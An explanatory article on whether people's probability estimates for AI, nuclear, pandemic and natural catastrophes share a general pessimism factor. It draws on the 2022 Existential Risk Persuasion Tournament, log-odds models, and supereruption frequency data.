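# The General Pessimism Factor in People's Estimates of Catastrophic Risks

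## What does it mean for one person's risk estimates to share a common factor?

People who give a high probability to a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) also tend to give high probabilities to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. The general pessimism factor is the part of a person's estimates that is high or low across all these risks. "Pessimism" means only that the person's estimates are higher than other people's, and they may turn out to be right. Most of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, whose participants estimated all these risks using the same definitions. In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years.

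The pattern matters because people's estimates of AI risk vary widely and are usually quoted without the same person's estimates of other risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. Most researchers fall well between the two. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, a gap that arises when a minority gives much higher estimates than the rest.

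Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. One gives high figures for every disaster, while the other gives a high figure only for AI. Should a reader treat the two figures alike?

### Three forecasters on one scale

The table gives three invented forecasters' probabilities for four catastrophes by 2100, with the log-odds in brackets. A natural catastrophe is one with no human cause, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption.

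| Risk | Ana | Ben | Cal | Ana minus Ben (log-odds) | Cal minus Ben (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% (−1.39) | 2% (−3.89) | 20% (−1.39) | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Nuclear war | 10% (−2.20) | 1% (−4.60) | 1% (−4.60) | 2.40 | 0 |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% (−2.20) | 1% (−4.60) | 1% (−4.60) | 2.40 | 0 |
| Natural catastrophe | 0.2% (−6.21) | 0.02% (−8.52) | 0.02% (−8.52) | 2.30 | 0 |

Ana thinks each of the four disasters is ten times as likely as Ben does, and a useful scale should show that. Differences in percentage points don't, because her estimate is 18 points higher than his for AI but only 0.18 points higher for natural catastrophe. On that scale, they seem to disagree about AI and hardly at all about asteroids.

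On the log-odds scale, equal ratios of odds are equal distances apart. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in this case −1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and anything less likely has negative log-odds. Multiplying the odds by ten always adds 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. For very small probabilities, the odds are almost equal to the probability, so Ana's tenfold higher figure for natural catastrophe puts her almost exactly 2.30 above Ben. At 20%, the odds are noticeably larger than the probability. Ana's odds for AI are about 12 times Ben's, which is a gap of 2.51 in log-odds.

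The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) combined its members' estimates on some of the more subjective catastrophe questions by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds. For Ana's and Ben's AI estimates of 20% and 2%, this method gives about 6.7%, while the ordinary average is 11%.

A drawback of the log-odds scale is that it gives great weight to differences between tiny numbers, even though people may not take those differences very seriously. If one person writes 0.1% and another 0.01%, and both mean "almost certainly not", they are as far apart in log-odds as Ana and Ben are on asteroids. An answer of exactly 0% has no log-odds, so an analyst has to drop it or replace it with a small number.

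### Splitting an estimate into parts

A simple model divides each estimate into three pieces:

log-odds of person i on risk j = average level of risk j + person effect of i + risk-specific part of i on j

The average level differs between risks because nearly everyone thinks some disasters are more likely than others. The person effect is a single number for each forecaster, which measures how far that person's estimates are above or below a reference level on every risk. The risk-specific part is whatever remains.

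A survey would average each risk over all the respondents, but with three invented people it is easier to use Ben's figures as the average, which makes his person effect zero. Ana's person effect, calculated from the three risks other than AI, is then the mean of 2.40, 2.40 and 2.30, or 2.37. Adding this to Ben's log-odds for AI predicts that Ana will say about 18%, and she says 20%. Cal's person effect from the same three risks is zero, which predicts 2% for AI, but he also says 20%. Ana's AI figure therefore adds very little to her other answers, while Cal's almost entirely reflects his view of AI in particular.

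The calculation should leave out AI. Averaging all four risks would give Cal a person effect of 0.63, even though he agrees with Ben exactly on three of them, because his one high answer would raise the measure of his general level. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg took the same precaution when he studied how Swedes perceived the risk of nuclear waste. In *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, Sjöberg (1996) explained that he measured a person's "general risk sensitivity" as the mean of their ratings of several risks unrelated to radiation. He found that some people worried about virtually all risks and others about almost none. His account of perceived risk had three components, which were general sensitivity, attitude to the technology and a specific fear of radiation. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) reported that a model of this kind explained well over 30–40% of the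 variance in perceived risk. That figure is for the three components together, and it concerns ratings of risk, which are not probabilities.

Research on professional judgment makes a similar division. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. Part of such variation is "level noise", meaning that some judges are harsher than others across all cases. Another part is "pattern noise", which arises because a judge who is harsh in general may still be lenient towards particular offences or defendants. Level noise corresponds to the person effect and pattern noise to the risk-specific part. The match is imperfect because judges also vary from day to day, and if a forecaster answers each question only once, we can't tell a settled view of a risk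 from a passing one. Calling variation "noise" also presupposes that it is error, which the term "person effect" does not.

The common factor also does not measure forecasting skill. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* applies a model with separate terms for persons and questions to a geopolitical forecasting tournament, where the person term reflects how well each person forecast. Scoring people this way requires questions with known outcomes, so no one can yet do it for forecasts about 2100.

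### From one correlation to a factor

A correlation across people describes how two sets of answers go together. On a graph with estimates for AI on one axis and for nuclear war on the other, each forecaster is a dot. If people who give above-average estimates for AI tend to do the same for nuclear war, the dots slope upward and the correlation is positive, with a maximum of 1. The correlation depends on each person's position relative to other people. Ana's 0.2% for natural catastrophe is small, but it is high for that question, so it contributes to a positive correlation just as her 20% for AI does.

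Suppose the model above holds, and the risk-specific parts are unrelated to one another and vary equally for every risk. Then the correlation between people's estimates of any two risks equals the share of the variance between people that comes from the person effect. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that half of the disagreement about any one risk, measured as variance in log-odds, comes from differences in how high people's estimates are in general.

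One positive correlation cannot show that the model holds. Estimates for AI and engineered pandemics might correlate because some people expect AI to help design pathogens, a belief that has no bearing on asteroids. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that a "general factor of doom" drives many people's answers, but accepted that some pairs of questions ought to correlate and wanted to see answers to more than two questions.

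The algebra also shows that two risks are too few. In a one-factor model, each risk has a "loading", a number for how strongly the factor shows up in estimates of that risk, and the correlation between two risks is the product of their loadings. Two risks give only one correlation from which to find two loadings. A correlation of 0.36 could be 0.6 × 0.6, 0.9 × 0.4, or many other products. TIBCO's *Model Identification*, a page from a statistical software manual, gives this as perhaps the simplest example of a model whose parameters the data cannot determine. Three risks give three correlations for three loadings. As lecture notes from the University of Toronto show, the loadings can then be found once someone has chosen the sign of one of them, but no equation is left over to test the model. Four risks give six correlations for four loadings, which leaves two restrictions that the data could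 violate.

The four risks can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each division gives a product of the two correlations within its pairs. Under a single factor, all three products must be equal. If AI and pandemic estimates correlate at 0.7, nuclear and natural at 0.6, and every other pair at 0.2, then all six correlations are positive, but the products are 0.42, 0.04 and 0.04. A single factor can't produce this pattern, because the estimates form two clusters that are only weakly linked.

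Psychologists say that a set of measures forms a "positive manifold" when every pair correlates positively. If a single factor influences a person's estimates of every risk, those estimates should at least show this pattern, though real data seldom fit it perfectly. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, notes that batteries of intelligence tests often contain low, zero or even negative correlations, and treats these as a reason to examine the anomalous items more closely before rejecting a general factor.

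However, a positive manifold does not show what caused it. Van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues (2017) point out in *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?* that factor analysis of such data must mathematically produce a general factor. In their example, lakes with cleaner water have more varied life, so a statistician could extract a "lake health" factor from the measurements. Biologists do not believe in any such hidden quantity; clean water supports more life, and more life improves the water. A person's risk estimates might affect one another in a similar way, if alarm about AI led someone to read about pandemics and then raise their estimate of pandemic risk too. The estimates might also correlate because each draws on many separate beliefs, and any two share a few of them.

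A good statistical fit may not show which of these accounts is right. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) report in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a model of mutual influence and a one-factor model can imply the same pattern of correlations. They say a factor can be read either as a real quantity that causes the measurements, as temperature causes the readings of several thermometers, or as a summary that causes none of them, like an economic index of many companies' fortunes. The general pessimism factor can safely be read as a summary of people's risk estimates, but other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether it also causes them.

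### Estimates, events and groups

People discussing these correlations often confuse three questions: whether estimates of different risks correlate, whether the disasters themselves are linked, and whether one group gives higher estimates than another.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, observes that advances in AI will probably come with greater danger from bioweapons, and so finds it unsurprising that people who worry about one also worry about the other. Such a link between events produces a correlation across people when they disagree about something that affects both risks, such as how fast AI will advance, and carry that disagreement into both estimates. If every forecaster held the same view of AI and its effect on bioweapons, they would all give the same answers and there would be no variation to correlate.

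The table doesn't show whether a person sees the risks as linked. Ben gives 2% for AI and 1% for an engineered pandemic, and he could give those same numbers whether or not he thinks the two are independent. If he does, he should put the chance of both at 0.02%, but if he thinks AI would be the cause of any engineered pandemic, he should put it at 1%.

Differences between groups can also look like a general factor. For example, one panel's estimates might scatter around 20% for AI and 10% for nuclear war, and another's around 2% and 1%, with no correlation between the two estimates within either panel. Pooling the panels would still produce a strong positive correlation, due entirely to the gap between them. Conversely, two panels with identical averages might each be full of people like Ana and Ben, so that the estimates correlate within each panel. A pooled correlation is therefore worth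 checking within each group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists the correlation of risk estimates across topics and the gap between domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts) as separate findings of the XPT. Clancy links them, arguing from the correlation that either the experts are too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic. That inference needs the further premise that whatever makes some people's estimates higher than others' in general also explains the gap between the two groups.

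Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, objected that a leading theory of risk perception seemed to explain 60% or more of the variance only because its proponents had analysed averages. It explained about 20% of the variance among individuals. One remedy is to model differences between groups and between individuals together, as Hohl and Gaskell (2008) did in *European Public Perceptions of Food Risk* with survey data from 25 countries. They attributed differences in people's worry about food partly to the country they lived in and partly to their own sensitivity to risks in general.

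### Why one person might be high on everything

A person effect like Ana's has three main possible explanations. She may hold beliefs about the world that reasonably raise several estimates together, for instance that governments handle dangerous technologies badly or that societies recover poorly from large shocks. Her temperament, or her mood that day, may affect all her judgments of danger, regardless of the arguments about each risk. Or she and Ben may feel much the same about these disasters but use small numbers differently, so that she puts "very unlikely" at 10% and he puts it at 1%. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same person.

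## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better forecasts, ran the XPT online from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, and 15 people who worked on catastrophic risks in general.

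Earlier estimates were hard to compare because people defined the risks differently. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that definitions of AI risk in the literature ranged from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. The organisers therefore spent about six months writing precise definitions. They defined extinction, for example, as the world's population falling below 5,000.

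Shared definitions matter when looking for a general pessimism factor because, without them, someone with a low bar for "catastrophe" will give high probabilities for every kind of disaster. That person would look like a general pessimist even if they expected the same future as everyone else.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Throughout, participants also wrote explanations, which came to more than five million words.

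All participants answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so nuclear specialists gave estimates for AI and AI specialists gave estimates for pandemics. Researchers can therefore compare each person's answers across risks, but most of the questions were outside most experts' fields. An AI researcher who knows little about nuclear strategy may fall back on a general sense of how dangerous the world is. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and some chose to answer them all.

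The organisers paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For the shorter-run questions, the institute set money aside to be paid to accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. No one can collect a prize for being right about 2100, so on those questions it rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. However, the headline results use people's own beliefs about 2100, which it did not pay for.

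### The headline estimates

The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each subject, and those in the other two rows come from all the experts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts minus superforecasters (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 0.93 |
| Any extinction | 6% | 1% | 1.84 |
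| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2% | 1.90 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 2.09 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2.01 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. In log-odds, however, the two gaps are nearly the same, because the experts' odds of extinction are about 8.1 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.5 times for nuclear war.

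The groups also differ more about extinction than about catastrophe. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that experts thought about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, while superforecasters thought about 11% would. This calculation is rough because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, but part of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after a disaster begins.

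To find out whether some people are generally pessimistic, we need to compare each person's answers across questions, because the group medians have more than one possible explanation. The gaps between experts and superforecasters are similar for AI and nuclear war, as we would expect if experts gave higher estimates for every risk. But the same medians could arise if AI specialists were alarmed only about AI and nuclear specialists only about nuclear war, with no individual high on both. The two groups also gave almost identical medians for extinction from natural causes, so the gap does not cover every risk.

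### How strongly the estimates went together

That comparison produced the tournament's main result for the general pessimism factor. The Forecasting Research Institute says that participants with higher risk estimates for AI also tended to have higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapon use, and describes the estimates as "highly correlated across topics". Rodriguez put this to Karger as a criticism of the tournament, since general optimism or pessimism might have affected the results. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the correlation was one of the most interesting findings. He thought it could reflect different beliefs about how fragile the world is, but accepted that some people might just be far too optimistic or pessimistic.

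The institute's public summaries give the direction of the correlation but not its size. They also contain no separate correlations for experts and superforecasters, and no factor analysis.

The size of the correlation greatly affects how well we can predict one estimate from another. Suppose that people's log-odds have a standard deviation of 2.30 on both AI and nuclear war, which corresponds to a factor of ten in the odds, and that one forecaster's odds of a nuclear catastrophe are ten times the average. If the correlation is 0.8, we should expect that person's odds for AI to be about 6.3 times the average, but if it is 0.3, we should expect only about twice the average. Both correlations are positive, but with the lower one, most of the disagreement about AI has little to do with people's general level of pessimism.

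The coefficient also depends on how an analyst calculates it. For example, nine forecasters could each answer 1%, 2% or 3% for AI and 1%, 2% or 3% for nuclear war, with one person for each possible combination. Their two sets of answers would be unrelated. If a tenth person answered 50% for both, the correlation across all ten would be 0.997 using percentages, 0.88 using log-odds and 0.29 using only the rank order of the answers. A single very worried participant can therefore produce a high correlation even when the other participants' estimates are unrelated.

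Very low answers cause a similar difficulty on the log-odds scale. In the tournament's published data, 7 of 163 forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear war. Whether those zeros are replaced with one in a million or one in a trillion could noticeably change the correlation, although the choice would not reflect anything the forecasters believed. A rank correlation avoids the problem because all the zeros share the lowest rank.

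Participants may also have taken their numbers from the same source. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a century at 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38%, 0.01% and 0.074%. Someone who copied Ord would be far above these medians on AI and pandemics but only slightly above on nuclear war. Copying could therefore help explain a correlation between estimates of AI and pandemic risk, but much less of their link with estimates of nuclear risk. The comparison is inexact because Ord's "existential catastrophe" includes outcomes other than extinction.

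### Could the two groups create the correlation?

The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for both AI and nuclear war, so pooling the two groups could explain some of the correlation. The table below describes eight invented people, four in each group, one for each combination of answers.

| Group | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% or 4% | 1% or 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% or 0.4% | 0.1% or 0.2% |

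Among these experts, those who say 4% for AI are no more likely to give the higher figure for nuclear war than those who say 2%. The same pattern holds among the superforecasters, so the correlation within each group is zero. Across all eight people, however, the correlation in log-odds is about 0.92, because the experts all give higher figures than the superforecasters for both risks.

The real groups overlap a great deal, unlike those in this example. We can estimate how much the gap between the real groups could contribute to the correlation by assuming that the differences in median log-odds, 2.09 for AI extinction and 2.01 for nuclear extinction, applied to all 80 experts. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of 2.30 and were unrelated across the two risks, pooling the groups would give a correlation of only about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 1.10, a factor of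 three in the odds, it would be about 0.46.

Estimates within most of the XPT's groups vary by a factor of ten or more, so the lower figure is probably closer. If the institute's "highly correlated" means a correlation of roughly 0.6 or 0.7 on this scale, the gap between experts and superforecasters is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. Some people would also have to give consistently higher estimates than others in their group. This conclusion is tentative because the calculation treats differences between medians as differences between averages and assumes that estimates of the two risks have the same spread.

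Separating experts from superforecasters would not remove every effect of this kind, because the experts were also a mixed group. About 42% of them, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on preventing human extinction. If the roughly 34 experts who had attended gave higher estimates for several risks than the other 46, the estimates would correlate among the experts too. Those who had attended really would tend to give high estimates for several risks, but the reason might be shared reading and friends rather than temperament.

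### Who took part and who stayed

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were in many ways a "convenience sample". The organisers approached people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which were experts. Those who took part were perhaps younger than the people we usually call experts, and all were willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks online. The medians summarise these 80 people's forecasts and don't obviously apply to any well-defined population of experts.

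Some people with extreme views probably stayed away. Three superforecasters told Karger that they did not consider the risks serious and would not enjoy forecasting them, and he suspected that some of the most worried experts preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Losing people from both extremes would make the remaining participants more alike in their overall pessimism, while leaving most of their disagreements about particular risks. This would tend to weaken the correlation between estimates of different risks, so it's not a good explanation for the correlation the organisers found.

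Experts dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the rates as 51% and 19%, which would leave about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. A correlation calculated only from people who finished would then give superforecasters almost twice the weight of experts. Karger thought the dropouts made it hard to measure how much people had changed their minds, but was less worried about the overall medians, because those who stayed had not changed much.

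*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports minimal convergence during the tournament. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference in percentage points more than halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, since news about AI during those months might have affected people's answers.

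The lack of movement is some evidence against one version of the temperament explanation, in which people's estimates mainly reflect their mood on the day they answer. If that were true, we would expect large changes over four months. A lasting disposition or settled beliefs would fit the results better. But participants also had a reason to stay consistent, because they had written down their earlier answers and defended them in front of teammates.

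### Agreement about the near future

People who disagreed strongly about AI risk made similar forecasts about the next few years. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that median answers to the short-run questions differed little between the third of participants most concerned about AI and the third least concerned. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, likewise reports that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

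This is hard to reconcile with a disposition that affects every forecast, because someone who always expects the worst, or always gives extreme answers, should stand out on questions about 2024 as well as 2100. The tournament's evidence fits better with a difference that appears when people think about distant and unprecedented dangers.

A tendency towards optimism or pessimism might still affect forecasts on the long-run questions, and its effect could be greatest there because people have the least information to restrain it. Recent data keep people's forecasts of next year's events close together, and forecasters know that others will soon see whether they were right. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. Their evidence concerns the people most worried about AI, but sceptics do not face feedback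 about 2100 either.

The short-run questions were also a poor test of pessimism, because many of them were not about anything bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions with known outcomes, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. It isn't obvious whether a pessimist about AI should expect a benchmark score to be high or low. The domain experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, against the superforecasters' $4.50, and they expected machines to capture nearly twice as much carbon dioxide from the air. However, only nine of the tournament's experts specialised in climate.

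Experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, but the two groups disagreed much more about its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. Pessimism would not explain the experts' higher forecast for growth. A greater readiness to expect large changes could explain why they gave higher probabilities to both explosive growth and extinction.

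A later project by the institute found that answering even well-chosen short-run questions would do little to settle the long-run dispute. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1%, and 11 who were concerned, whose median was 25%. The participants considered dozens of possible developments before 2030 and estimated how much each would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that learning the answer to the best single question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Agreement about the next few years therefore gives people little reason to agree about 2100.

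Comparing people by their concern about AI also mixes those who are pessimistic about risks in general with those who are worried mainly about AI. Ana and Cal, the invented forecasters who both gave 20% for AI, would be in the same group, even though only Ana gave high estimates for the other risks. To see whether general pessimism affects short-run forecasts, an analyst would need to sort people by their estimates for risks other than AI. We also can't learn much about how people use small probabilities from questions about prices and benchmark scores.

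## Does the pattern extend to asteroids and volcanoes?

The Forecasting Research Institute's correlation covers AI, biological risks and nuclear weapons, and a single belief about how powerful AI will become could reasonably raise a person's estimates for all three. Natural catastrophes are a better test of general pessimism, because AI barely affects how often asteroids hit the Earth or volcanoes erupt. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, that AI may amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They expect the risk from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets to stay the same or fall over the next decade.

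If anything, worry about AI should slightly lower a person's estimate for natural catastrophes, because an eruption in 2080 can't cause human extinction if AI has already killed everyone in 2060. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% should lower their estimate for natural catastrophes by at most a fifth. People who expect very capable AI might also expect it to help deflect asteroids or grow food after an eruption. Direct links between AI and natural hazards are therefore a poor explanation for a positive correlation between the two estimates.

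### Sorting people by their concern about AI

In a later version of his report, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) compared the third of XPT participants most concerned about AI with the third least concerned. The most concerned third gave a 0.14% probability of a natural catastrophe by the end of 2100, and the least concerned third gave 0.01%. The organisers' examples of natural catastrophes included solar flares and stellar explosions as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

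This is a 14-fold difference, or 2.64 in log-odds, slightly more than the gap between the invented forecasters Ana and Ben on the same risk. Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median as 0.05%. Clancy counts the gap between the thirds as evidence of bias, more probably among the experts than the superforecasters.

He gives no uncertainty ranges for the two figures, but answers varied so much that the ranges must be wide. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) analysed 159 participants' forecasts of extinction from natural causes. Nine answered zero, and among the rest the 95th percentile was about 66,500 times the 5th. If answers about natural catastrophe were spread as widely, and roughly followed a bell curve in log-odds, their standard deviation would be about 3.4. With 53 people in each third, a 95%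 range for the ratio between the two medians would run from about 3 to 70. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 14-fold.

This calculation treats Clancy's figures as medians, which they probably are. The highest forecast in Grilo's data amounts to a 50% chance that natural causes will end humanity by 2100. One answer that high would raise the mean of 53 people's forecasts to almost 1%, far above 0.14%.

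### Comparing experts with superforecasters

Karger instead took the natural risks as evidence that experts are not uniformly more worried than superforecasters. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said that before the tournament he had thought the experts might be more concerned about everything, perhaps because they were less well calibrated on improbable events. But the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from natural causes by 2100 was 0.004%, and the superforecasters' was virtually identical. He suggested that the groups agreed here because people can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth from millions of years of evidence, whereas there is no such record for AI.

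None of the tournament's expert groups specialised in asteroids or volcanoes, so the experts had no special knowledge of these risks and perhaps no professional reason to worry about them. Judging by their median, the typical expert was also willing to give a very small number, so experts' higher figures for AI can't simply reflect a reluctance to go below 0.1% or 1%.

Participants may have agreed partly because they had read the same work. Ord's estimate for natural existential catastrophe, which Hadshar lists beside the tournament's results, was 0.01% over about a century. That is only about twice the superforecasters' median for natural extinction, so a participant who copied it would have been close to the others, whereas one who copied his figure for AI would not.

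Clancy and Karger can both be right because Clancy compares individuals and Karger compares the medians of two groups. The table shows six invented people for whom both findings hold.

| Person | AI catastrophe | Natural catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 0.14% |
| Expert B | 5% | 0.04% |
| Expert C | 1% | 0.01% |
| Superforecaster A | 2% | 0.14% |
| Superforecaster B | 0.5% | 0.04% |
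| Superforecaster C | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Experts give higher estimates than superforecasters for AI, but the two groups have the same median for natural catastrophe, 0.04%. Within each group, people with higher estimates for AI also have higher estimates for natural catastrophe. The two people most concerned about AI, Experts A and B, give natural catastrophe an average of 0.09%, compared with 0.025% for the two least concerned, Superforecasters B and C.

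If the real data look like this, individuals differ in general pessimism, but those differences don't explain why experts give higher estimates for AI than superforecasters do. Clancy's comparison of thirds would then not establish that one of the two groups must be biased. To support that conclusion, he would need to show that experts also give higher estimates than superforecasters for natural catastrophe.

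The two findings also concern different outcomes, extinction and catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take events that are extremely rare in the historical record or unprecedented. An event that kills a tenth of humanity could be much smaller, and its death toll would depend more on what people did afterwards. Forecasters therefore have more room to disagree about catastrophe than about extinction, even if they accept the same geological evidence.

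The superforecasters' medians for different dates fit this account. For natural extinction, Hadshar gives 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100. Each works out at about one extinction every two million years, as we would expect if they applied a fixed natural rate. For natural catastrophe, the medians for the same dates are 0.0026%, 0.015% and 0.05%. The implied rate roughly doubles, from about one every 310,000 years up to 2030 to one every 160,000 years up to 2100. Eruptions and asteroid impacts won't become twice as frequent this century, so the superforecasters either expected societies to become more vulnerable or were making rougher guesses.

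### What the geological record implies

Natural hazards have left a long record, so it is possible to check whether the high or low figures are more reasonable, which no one can do for most of the risks in the tournament. The forecasts cover about 78 years, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. Over that period, a 0.14% chance means one catastrophe about every 56,000 years, while a 0.01% chance means one every 780,000 years.

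Large asteroids are too rare to support the higher figure. Willis and colleagues estimate that an object about 3 km across, which would cause devastation worldwide, hits the Earth about every 10 million years, so the chance of one hitting by 2100 is about 0.0008%. Objects about 300 metres across hit roughly every 100,000 years, which makes the chance 0.08% by 2100, but they would devastate only an area the size of a country. Impacts therefore add little to the chance of a global catastrophe unless medium-sized ones often kill hundreds of millions of people.

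Supereruptions, the largest class of volcanic eruption, are much more frequent. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues estimated in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018) that eruptions of at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material happen about every 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. Willis and colleagues use a similar figure of 15,000 years.

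Older estimates of how often supereruptions occur were much lower. A 2013 feature in *Nature* counted at least 19 eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock over the past 13.5 million years, or one every 710,000 years. The news site SciTechDaily cites an estimate of a 1% chance of a supereruption in the next 460 to 7,200 years, or one every 46,000 to 720,000 years. Counts like *Nature*'s miss eruptions whose deposits have eroded or lie buried. Rougier and colleagues attribute the difference between their method and earlier ones mainly to how they handled missing records and rounded magnitudes. Part of the gap may also come from defining a supereruption by mass in one case and by volume in the other.

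Under the tournament's definition, a supereruption is a catastrophe only if it kills more than 800 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people within five years. The table shows what share of supereruptions would need to be that deadly to produce each third's figure, if supereruptions were the only natural threat.

| Average time between supereruptions | Chance of one by 2100 | Share that must be catastrophes to give 0.14% | Share that must be catastrophes to give 0.01% |
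|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 years | 1.5% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 17,000 years | 0.46% | 31% | 2% |
| 48,000 years | 0.16% | 86% | 6% |
| 710,000 years | 0.011% | Impossible | 91% |

With the old count of one supereruption every 710,000 years, the least concerned third's 0.01% is about right if nearly every supereruption kills a tenth of humanity, and the more worried third's 0.14% is far too high. With the central modern estimate, 0.01% is right only if 98% of supereruptions kill less than a tenth of humanity. The midpoint between the two figures on the log-odds scale is 0.037%, so at the modern rate the more worried third is nearer the truth if more than about 8% of supereruptions would kill a tenth of humanity. Including other natural hazards lowers this threshold a little.

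Estimates of the death toll are much less certain than estimates of the eruption rate. The main danger is that sulphur from the eruption forms a haze that blocks sunlight, cools the planet and ruins harvests for several years. Willis and colleagues say that researchers understand the regional effects of supereruptions reasonably well, but that incomplete records and uncertain models limit what they know about the global ones. According to SciTechDaily, the last eruption that *Nature's* definition would clearly include was Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have blamed it for reducing the human population to about 10,000, but others dispute this. Either way, Toba is a poor guide to what would happen to 8 billion people with farms, food stores and international trade.

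*Volcanic winters have happened before*, an article adapted from a longer report on global cooling, estimates that volcanic cooling of more than 1°C over land has about a 20% chance of occurring per century and an expected toll of about 200,000 deaths a year, averaged over time. Together these figures imply that a typical event of this kind would kill about 100 million people, or just over 1% of humanity, which is well short of a catastrophe in the tournament's sense. The article attributes most of the expected harm to milder events, with 1–4°C of cooling, and suggests that eruptions smaller than supereruptions may be a major threat.

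Even so, 0.14% is compatible with this model, because a 0.14% chance over 78 years of an event that kills 800 million people contributes about 14,000 expected deaths a year, only 7% of the model's total. The model is the work of one person, who stresses the uncertainty. But the model and the modern eruption rate together suggest that the more worried third may well be closer to the truth.

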